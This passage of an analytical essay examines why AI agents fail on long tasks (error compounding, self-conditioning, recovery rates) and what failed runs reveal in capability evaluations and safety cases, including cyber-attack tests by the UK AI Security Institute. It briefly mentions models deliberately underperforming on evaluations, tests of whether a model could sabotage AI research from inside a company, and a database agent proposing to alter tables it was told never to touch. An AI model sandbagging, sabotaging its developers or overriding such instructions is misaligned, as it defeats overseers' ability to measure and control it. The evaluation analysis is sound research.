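Hilton conceded that his model leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one, as Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors. In a reply, Ord welcomed the proposal and described his own model as a null hypothesis that he expected a better model to beat. He thought it more natural for an agent to face its subtasks one after another, each with its own random chance of success. Hilton agreed that in the ideal model longer tasks would contain both more subtasks and harder ones, but he doubted that METR's data were enough to estimate the extra parameters.

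Hilton's model derives its success curve from a comparison of two highest numbers, with no sequence of events. Reading that curve as a survival curve would imply that the hazard rate halves between the start of a task and the 50% horizon. A mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates gives exactly the same curve if the rates follow an exponential distribution. The success curve therefore can't show whether an agent failed a ten-hour task because errors piled up over ten hours or because one part of the task was too hard for it.

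### What repeated runs add

When METR ran an agent on the same task repeatedly, the agent tended to succeed every time or fail every time. If each run of a task at the agent's 50% horizon were a coin flip, six runs would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Unanimous results should be more common across all of METR's tasks, because many are far from the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of sets of six runs should be unanimous if runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. The actual figure was 83%, so much of what looks like chance in the average success curve comes from differences between tasks.

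Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard rate changes within a task. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a task twice in a row as to succeed once at a task twice as long. This stays true when easy and hard tasks are mixed. In the two-type example above, an agent would succeed in both runs at 56% of one-hour tasks and complete 56% of two-hour tasks in a single run. Requiring two successes is like making the task more than twice as long if the hazard rate falls during the task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

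In METR's older data, requiring two successes from GPT-5 was like making the task about 23% longer, with a 95% interval from 9% to 45%. A constant hazard rate predicts 100%. The increase was also clearly below 100% for the other four leading models in that release, which points to a hazard rate that rises during a task. For these figures, Zhao used runs launched at different times, because a shared fault, such as a broken server, can make runs launched together agree. In the newer data, the same test clearly indicated a rising rate for three of the five leading models that had enough runs. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, and counted all pairs of runs, the test gave no clear result for any of the ten leading models. No model in either release showed clear signs of a falling rate.

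This is evidence against the reassuring reading of Hamilton's result, but it doesn't establish that agents get worse as they go. Zhao's test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If longer tasks are harder per minute, as in Hilton's account, the runs could show the same pattern even if no agent's errors were compounding. Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by running agents many times on the same task, cut off at different points, and by planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

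## Do errors strike every step alike, or do they cluster?

To test whether early errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's run and looked at what it did next. They used a task so simple that they could count every mistake. They gave the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, because each prompt told it which word came next and the dictionary stayed in its context.

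### How a model's own errors lead to more errors

The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and answered directly without writing their reasoning. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs. If a model's step success rate stayed at 99%, its share of error-free runs would not fall below 50% until turn 69. For that share to fall to 50% at turn 15, the step success rate has to average about 95.5%.

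Single turns also became less accurate as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just one early mistake carried into later answers. It could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history contained no errors, so length accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they named self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is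 likely to continue with another mistake.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but inserting errors into it still made them less accurate.

The effect disappeared in thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer rather than the likely one, and the software drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Deleting all but the most recent turns reduced it, but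 this works because the model needs only the running total from its past, whereas an agent debugging a program needs to know what it has already tried.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers in a reply. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the product rule, that implies one uncorrected error in about 1,900 steps for Claude and one in about 540 for Gemini. These three thinking models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

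However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so soon. The 15-turn result counts only runs with no errors, so a run is excluded at its first error, when the model has no earlier errors to condition on. More generally, if one error is enough to fail a task, later errors cannot lower the end-to-end success rate further.

Errors that follow the first one can mislead anyone who estimates the step success rate by averaging over whole runs. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% after that. It completes 60.5% of 50-step tasks without an error, the same share as if its accuracy never dropped. But its average over all the steps it takes, including those after an error, is only 95%. Someone who assumed a 95% success rate at every step would predict that the agent completes only 7.7% of these tasks without an error.

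A more recent experiment shows that error rates can also differ between parts of the same step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the record's code, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had already appeared. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong. Its error rate on copying the code and adding the numbers stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The chance of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

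Even that rise came largely from the work getting harder. Duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps back could only occur late in a run, and the model missed many of them. False alarms also became more common as the number of codes to remember grew, from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740. But the model was no worse late in the run at catching duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back. An overall error rate that climbs during a run can therefore reflect harder steps rather than a decline in the model's performance on steps of the same difficulty.

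Serval also introduced an error by raising the model's count by ten partway through. In all 20 runs, the count stayed ten too high. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to it within two steps. This problem differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding one correctly, but to a wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, every later step would be correct even though the resulting counts were all wrong.

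Both experiments use artificial tasks. Self-conditioning is harder to find in ordinary agent work, where people can disagree about whether a step was correct. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks for cases in which an agent repeated or built on its own mistakes. They estimate that these made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The notes describe what went wrong but can't show that the agent would have done better with an error-free history.

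*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a narrower case, in which agents built on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. The paper points out that the harness puts the failed call into the context along with the error message, so the model can copy it. The usual explanation is that the model did not understand the error message. Deleting the failed call doesn't solve the problem, because it restores the context that produced the call. A model that always picks its most likely action will then make the same call again unless the context changes in some other way.

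### Does success fall faster than the product rule predicts?

If errors lead to more errors, we might expect long tasks to go worse than the product rule predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report this in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With a standard harness, the mean success rate was 76% on short tasks, which take a person up to five minutes, and 52% on very long ones, which take two hours or more. They call the decline "super-linear", meaning faster than independent errors would produce.

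To check this, they assume that a long task (30 minutes to two hours) has four times as many steps as a short one. The product rule predicts that a model's success rate on long tasks will be its rate on short tasks raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B this gives 33%, but the actual rate was 22%. They report this comparison on long tasks for only one model, so the table uses their results to extend it to all ten.

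| Model | Success on short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Actual on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
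| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the product rule predicts. The two exceptions are within the margin of error. For example, Qwen3 30B's true success rate on short tasks could be as low as 67%, which would lower the prediction to 20%. Mistral Small did about twice as well as predicted, too large a difference to be noise.

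The claim has more support on medium tasks, which take a person 5 to 30 minutes. If these have twice as many steps as short ones, six of the ten models did worse than predicted, and Mistral Nemo did much worse (12% instead of 29%). But if the doubling continues and very long tasks have eight times as many steps as short ones, all ten models did better than predicted on those. Average success was also slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones, which doesn't fit any constant error rate.

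The comparison also depends on the assumed number of steps, which varies with the type of work. In Khanal and colleagues' examples, a successful run takes four to six steps on a short software task and three to five on a short document task. Long software tasks take about four times as many steps as short ones, but some long document tasks take only about one and a half times as many. Their partial-credit scores also fall more for software, from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long tasks, than for documents, from 0.74 to 0.71. Averaging over easy and hard tasks would also flatten the decline, as it does in METR's data.

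Khanal and colleagues explain their result by saying that errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if the average success rate of each step is fixed, positive correlation makes it more likely that all the steps succeed. Take two steps that each succeed 90% of the time. If they are independent, both succeed in 81% of runs. If they always succeed or fail together, both succeed in 90%. In general,

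P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + covariance,

where the covariance is positive when the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together.

The same thing happens over longer tasks when whole runs tend to go well or badly. Suppose an agent does ten steps, each with an average success rate of 90%. If errors are independent, 35% of runs are error-free. Now suppose the success rate is 99% at every step in half the runs and 81% in the other half. Runs still average one error each, but 51% are error-free because most errors fall in the bad runs.

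The mistake is in the mathematical appendix to *Beyond pass@1*. It shows that positive correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but then wrongly concludes that error-free runs become rarer. In the example with two steps that always succeed or fail together, its formula gives at most a 75% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 90%.

Confusion can still hurt an agent if it makes later steps worse than they would otherwise have been. The average success rate then falls, and the agent loses chances to recover. Correlation between errors doesn't cause either effect on its own.

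Some of the evidence that Khanal and colleagues offer for correlation better fits the explanation that longer tasks are harder from the beginning. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had completed one subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. An agent that fails this early has had relatively little time to accumulate errors.

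### A few steps can cause most of the failures

Some steps are hard for a model even when its history contains no errors. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this with two puzzles whose solutions were described in the prompt. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping along a line. The model chose each move in a separate call that showed the current position but not its earlier answers, so it could not correct them.

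On Tower of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. On Checkers Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The errors were mostly in writing out the new position rather than in choosing the move. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one.

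Majority voting helps with scattered errors but can make consistent ones worse. Pushkin and Abbé asked the model for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. If the model gives the right answer with chance p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with chance

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

This turns 90% into 99.9%, but it turns 40% into 23%. More votes would lower the 23% further.

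The next table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle. LEAD, the researchers' own method, also has the model write out several moves ahead whenever its answers for a single move disagree.

| Checkers per side | Moves needed | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
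| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never the 255-move one. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong, which longer puzzles don't necessarily have. An evaluator who tested only the 255-move puzzle would conclude that GPT-5.2 can't solve puzzles of this length, though it got most of the moves right.

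The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard. How hard a move was depended on where the model started. In the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that move. When it started one move earlier and continued through the hard one, it was right 74% of the time, and when it started two or three moves earlier, it was always right. LEAD therefore combines predictions from several starting points.

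Puzzles with a known solution differ greatly from office work, but METR's repeated runs show a similar division between whole tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, so one might have expected it to succeed about half the time on each of these tasks.

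Whether errors cluster affects how much a user gains by trying again. If every task were a coin flip, an agent with six attempts would succeed at least once on 98% of them. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds. A hard step in some tasks would explain the gap, but so would a missing skill that the whole task depends on, or a broken task. The results for whole tasks don't show which steps the agent got wrong.

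### Where long runs break down

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way to find the point at which agents start to fail. The researchers either insert extra steps that the agent can't skip or join several tasks into one. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent that clicks the same button 50 times doesn't make the task longer. Buying headphones under $200 on a shopping site, for instance, takes eight actions.

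One study collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, covering web browsing, operating-system work, databases and simulated robotics. In each area, success dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. Web agents reached this point after only a few extra subtasks, while agents working with operating systems and databases reached it later. In simulated robotics, agents did badly when tasks were made even slightly longer.

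Under the product rule with a constant error rate, the success rate falls by the most percentage points over the first steps, when it is highest. A slow decline followed by a sharp drop does not fit this pattern. But the HORIZON charts show task length in subtasks rather than actions, and the number of actions in a subtask varies. A sharp drop could occur where the added subtasks contain more actions, or harder ones.

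The researchers also used a language model to classify what went wrong in the failed runs. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a substantial part of the failures. In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payment tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them, even though the instruction is still in its context. This risk hardly exists in a short task. A single planning error near the start can also make all the later work useless, even if the agent carries it out perfectly.

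One run can belong to several of these categories. When two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84, so it reproduced that person's judgments well, but the experts' lower agreement shows that another person might have counted the causes differently.

A longer history can also hurt when the task hasn't changed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study of web agents that succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks within a longer interaction. The information they needed was still in their context, but they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. This is better evidence against a constant error rate than the review's finding that failure "compounds non-linearly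 with task length". That finding would also be true if every step had the same independent chance of error.

Other evidence suggests that breakdowns come suddenly. Chen and colleagues discuss Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some in which it fell into a loop and rarely got out. These collapses were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. The survey also describes a study of coding agents in which capable models found the right part of the program but failed after that, so their failures clustered at one stage of the work.

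Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is a useful null model but that no general theory yet explains how agents fail on long tasks. Runs that are either fine or badly derailed are an example of the positive correlation described above.

### What recovery does to the arithmetic

All of this concerns how errors arise, but recovery matters too, as the earlier example with clean, contaminated and lost runs showed. A simpler model leaves out the lost runs, so that an agent is either on track or off track. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 5% chance of making an error, and one that is off track has a 50% chance of recovering. If xₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

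xₙ₊₁ = 0.95xₙ + 0.5(1 − xₙ).

The agent starts on track, so the chance is 95% after one step and about 93% after two. It then settles where as many agents are recovering as are going wrong:

x = 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 91%.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 50% chance of recovering at each step. About 91% of runs will be on track after ten steps, and the share will be the same after ten thousand. Without recovery, only 0.6% would still be on track after 100 steps. If the chance of recovery were 10% instead of 50%, the long-run share would be 67%. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, could therefore do serious damage even when errors are repairable, by also making recovery less likely.

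Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often real agents recover from their errors. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. On desktop tasks, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors without outside help, typically within two steps. On web tasks, they repaired 32.8%, typically within three. The rate also varied between models. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

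The two-state model does not fit the share of errors that agents never repaired, although the short recovery times seem to fit it. With a 50% chance of recovery at every step, an agent would repair 97% of its errors within five steps. Real agents repaired many errors almost at once and left many others unrepaired for the rest of the run. A few repairs came much later, after as many as 78 steps on desktop tasks.

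Suppose instead that an agent makes an error at 5% of steps, repairs 54.8% of these errors immediately and never repairs the rest. It then makes a permanent error at about 2.3% of steps. It would complete about 10% of 100-step tasks, far more than the 0.6% without recovery but far less than 91%. The length at which it succeeds half the time would rise from 14 steps to 30. So if some errors are permanent, recovery slows the decline but does not stop it.

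This calculation treats every unrepaired error as fatal, but agents still completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they made errors and repaired none. They completed 60% when they repaired all their errors, but only 18% when they repaired just some. Partial repair was thus no better than none, as one would expect if a single remaining error is often enough to ruin a task. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a run with partial repair must contain at least two errors, and such runs may involve harder tasks.

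Duan and colleagues also looked at cases where an agent repaired one error and then made another. The agent repaired the second error 76% of the time when it was of the same type as the first, such as typing into the wrong box again, and 47.5% of the time when it was of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents learn from the first repair, but this gap could appear even without learning. The comparison only includes cases where the agent repaired the first error, which is therefore more likely to be of an easily repaired type, and a second error of that type would also be easy to repair.

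## What does a low end-to-end score reveal about competence at single steps?

An agent can't complete a task more often than it gets through the hardest step the task requires. If it completes a 50-step task in 90% of runs and every step is necessary, it must get each step right at least 90% of the time and average at least 99.8% over all the steps. A high score on a long task is therefore strong evidence of skill at single steps. A low score is much weaker evidence of a lack of skill, because either one hard step or small error rates over many steps can cause it. If an agent completes a 100-step task in 1% of runs, we can conclude only that at least one step has a success rate of about 95.5% or lower. The agent could be perfect at 99 of the steps and succeed at the remaining one 1% of the time.

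### What 20 failed runs rule out

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often see no successes at all. Suppose an agent fails 20 runs out of 20. Its true success rate may be zero, but an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would also fail all 20 runs more than a third of the time. If the true success rate is S, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − S) to the power 20. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for S gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

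S = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

A 13.9% success rate is not reassuring when the task is dangerous, because someone who ran the agent 20 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

For a task of n steps, the corresponding upper bound on the step success rate under the product rule is the nth root of S. The table shows the highest step success rate consistent with each number of failed runs.

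| Failed runs, with no successes | Upper bound on task success | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 87% | 97% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 96% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 70% | 93% | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 56% | 89% | 97.1% |

An agent that has failed a 200-step task 20 times in a row may still get 99% of the steps right. Even after 1,000 failures in a row, it may still get 97% right, because a small drop in the step success rate is enough to turn occasional success on a task this long into almost none.

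These percentages limit the geometric mean of the step success rates, which is the single rate that would give the same end-to-end result if every step had it. The ordinary average can be higher when steps differ in difficulty. On the 50-step task, an agent that was perfect at 49 steps and succeeded at the remaining one 13.9% of the time would average 98.3%, above the 96% in the table. The percentages also don't limit the success rate of any particular step, since any one step could be perfect.

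The calculation assumes that the 20 runs are independent attempts at the same task. If a broken server ruined all of them, the evaluator has seen only one failure. The number of runs also matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a pass rate alone does not show how precise it is as an estimate of the true success rate. An agent that never succeeds scores 0% whether it has 3 runs or 300, but the upper bound on its success rate is 63% after 3 runs and 1% after 300. The same paper separates success on a fixed set of tasks from success on the wider population they came from. Twenty failures at one hacking exercise do not set an upper bound on the agent's success rate at a different one.

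### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each complete a 100-step task in 1% of runs. The first has a 95.5% chance of getting each step right. The second always gets 99 of the steps right but succeeds at the remaining one only 1% of the time.

The two agents need very different help from a person. The even agent makes four or five errors in a typical attempt, at unpredictable steps. Doing one step for it raises its success rate from 1% to 1.05%. To give it a 50% chance of finishing, a person would have to take over about 85 of the 100 steps, or check its work throughout and correct the errors. The uneven agent always needs help at the same single step, and with that help it succeeds every time.

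If the task is dangerous, the two agents are also useful to different people. The even agent could help someone patient enough to go through its work and knowledgeable enough to recognize a wrong result. The uneven agent could help anyone who can do the one step it can't do. Its 99% failure rate offers almost no protection if that step is a phone call, but reflects a real barrier if only a few specialists in the world can do it.

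An evaluator who recorded only pass or fail could never tell the two agents apart, even over many runs, since both pass one run in a hundred. The evaluator needs to know where each run first went wrong. The even agent's first errors would be spread across the task, half of them within the first 15 steps, while the uneven agent's would all occur at the same step. Two failed runs of the even agent would first go wrong at the same step only about 2% of the time, so two or three detailed records are enough to tell the agents apart in this artificial case. Real agents usually have both scattered errors and a few hard steps, and telling those apart takes more runs.

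If the uneven agent gets stuck at step 10, even detailed records of its failed runs contain no evidence about steps 11 to 100. An evaluator can test those steps by starting the agent in the situation it would face after completing step 10. Repeating runs across many different tasks also helps. When an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of similar length, as METR found with GPT-5, scattered errors can't fully explain the failures.

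### How developers use failed runs as evidence of safety

AI developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. The evidence is usually a set of tests that the model fails.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how such an argument might apply to hacking. The developer starts from the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then identifies the easiest ways the model could cause harm, such as helping a person with no technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, small gradable exercises that require similar skills, and estimates how a slightly more skilled attacker would score on them unaided. If the untrained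 person scores below that level even with the model's help, the claim holds for that scenario.

The template also lists ways the argument can fail. The exercises may be poor substitutes for real attacks. The evaluators may not have brought out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it weak prompts or too few tools. A model might also underperform on purpose, although Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

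Goemans and colleagues distinguish between tests of an agent working alone and uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. When the threat is a person using a model, an uplift experiment measures it more directly, but it is expensive and hard to do well, and participants may not resemble real attackers in skill or determination. Goemans and colleagues concede that a lack of reliable uplift data makes an inability argument less credible. An autonomous run is cheaper, but its failure is only indirect evidence about what a person could do with the model.

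Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that a model can do well on tests of single skills and still fail at whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested one skill a hacker needs, which put it above an early-warning threshold. Google then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulated full attacks with several stages, and it completed none. Google took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was below its critical level, which it defines as giving attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

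Google's way of counting successes makes this pattern hard to interpret. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting through any stage of an attack. With 200 attempts, it would almost certainly solve any single-stage challenge. But it would get through four stages in a row only about once in 10,000 attempts, so it would probably solve none of 13 four-stage challenges, and its results would look much like Gemini's. Yet a person using this agent who could tell when a stage had worked, and could keep that result, would need only about ten attempts per stage, or 40 in all.

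The results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was such an agent. The new challenges were harder and more realistic than the older ones, so they may have required additional skills that the model lacked. Google's cybersecurity experts also reviewed the results before deciding, and Google kept its safeguards in place because the model had passed the warning threshold. But the 13 failures are better evidence of whether the model could carry out an attack alone than of how much it could help an attacker.

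Some threats depend on what the agent can do alone. The same report describes outside testers' work on whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research from within a company. They found that it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps, and judged it unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously in this way. No person would be helping the model in this case, because the worry is that it would act against the people around it. OpenAI likewise defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability by what a model can do without human intervention, or when given only a high-level goal. Failed autonomous runs are relevant to that threshold in a way that they are not to uplift.

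### The date and the setup

A failed run is evidence about one version of one model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models on an exercise called The Last Ones, in which they have to carry out a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed even once. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version then succeeded in 6 of 10. If all 32 steps were necessary and equally hard, this would take an improvement in the step success rate from 96.3% to 98.4%. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that attack, and a claim that models were unable to, based on those failures, would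 no longer have been true once the new version existed.

The earlier failures also did not show that models were bad at attacking industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute noted that the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the exercise that involved ordinary office computing. As with an agent that fails at step 10, the failure gave little evidence about what the model could have done afterwards.

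The setup of a test matters as much as its date. The institute gave Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Its results were still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expected them to improve further with a larger budget. An attacker with more money than the evaluator, or better prompts, might therefore succeed with a model that had failed every official run. Twenty failed runs support only the claim that, on that date and with those tools and that budget, the agent working alone completed the task rarely or never.

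### Testing the parts instead of the whole

Evaluators can get stronger evidence of inability by testing parts of a task separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that divides a task into milestones. The evaluator sets up the situation at the start of each milestone and runs the agent from there several times. If the agent fails every attempt at every milestone, the evaluator has direct evidence that it is weak throughout the task, which failed full runs can't provide.

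Testing each milestone separately can save many tests. Suppose attackers might make 1,000 complete attempts, each starting from the beginning, and the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that the chance of even one success is at most 1%. Each attempt must have at most a one in 100,000 chance of success. Showing this with whole runs would take about 300,000 failures in a row. If the agent must pass four milestones in sequence, 13 failures in a row at each milestone are enough, or 52 in all. So few are needed because the chance of completing the task is the product of the four milestone chances, which is very small even when each chance is only fairly small.

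Most of that advantage disappears if an attacker can save progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed ten times at each of four milestones. They ask how many more attempts, each a try at a single milestone, it could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. The answer is up to 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps each milestone it has passed. Saving progress makes the task easier because the agent no longer needs four successes in a row and can fail between them.

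The method also stops working when the agent is good at some of the parts. The evaluator can't issue the certificate if the agent succeeds even once at any tested milestone. A model that passes most tests of single skills, as Gemini 3 Pro did, would be unlikely to produce a record with no successes. It may fail every attempt only on the whole task, where failure reveals least about the parts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption, which could fail if a person gives the agent a useful hint or the agent learns from an earlier failure.

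### A jump from no successes to nothing but successes

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes three OpenAI models' attempts to break into the institute's hardest simulated network so far without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

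Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier simulations, it has no deliberately weak route for models to find. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to challenge models for much longer than it did. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

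Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no login credentials or internet access. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

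A high end-to-end score is strong evidence only about the steps a test includes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is at least 78% (again at 95% confidence), and it must be good at every step the simulation required. But the simulation did not require it to gain a first foothold from outside or avoid an alert defender, so the score is no evidence of whether it can do either.

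The jump from Sol to Astra is what we would expect from compounding errors. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate would be at most 22%. If the task were a chain of 100 necessary steps, raising the overall success rate from 22% to 78% would mean raising the success rate at each step from 98.5% to 99.75%. Those two step rates would look almost the same on a test of single steps. The real difference may be larger, since 22% and 78% are the closest overall rates consistent with the two records, but a moderate improvement at every step could be enough to take an agent from failing every attempt to completing every one.

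There are two other possible explanations. The institute observed that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its simulations before. If one necessary step required this kind of original research, Sol may have been like the uneven agent, competent at almost every step but blocked at one. Or Astra may make as many errors as Sol but repair more of them, which is plausible in runs that last many hours. Pass and fail counts are consistent with all three explanations. Records of where Sol's runs failed would help distinguish them, as would starting Sol at later points in the task.

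OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do alone, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with that rating. They don't show that Sol is useless to a skilled attacker. Even the claim that Sol can't succeed alone applies only to the setup tested, since Thesis9 reports the institute's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

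### Keeping a plan together is also an ability

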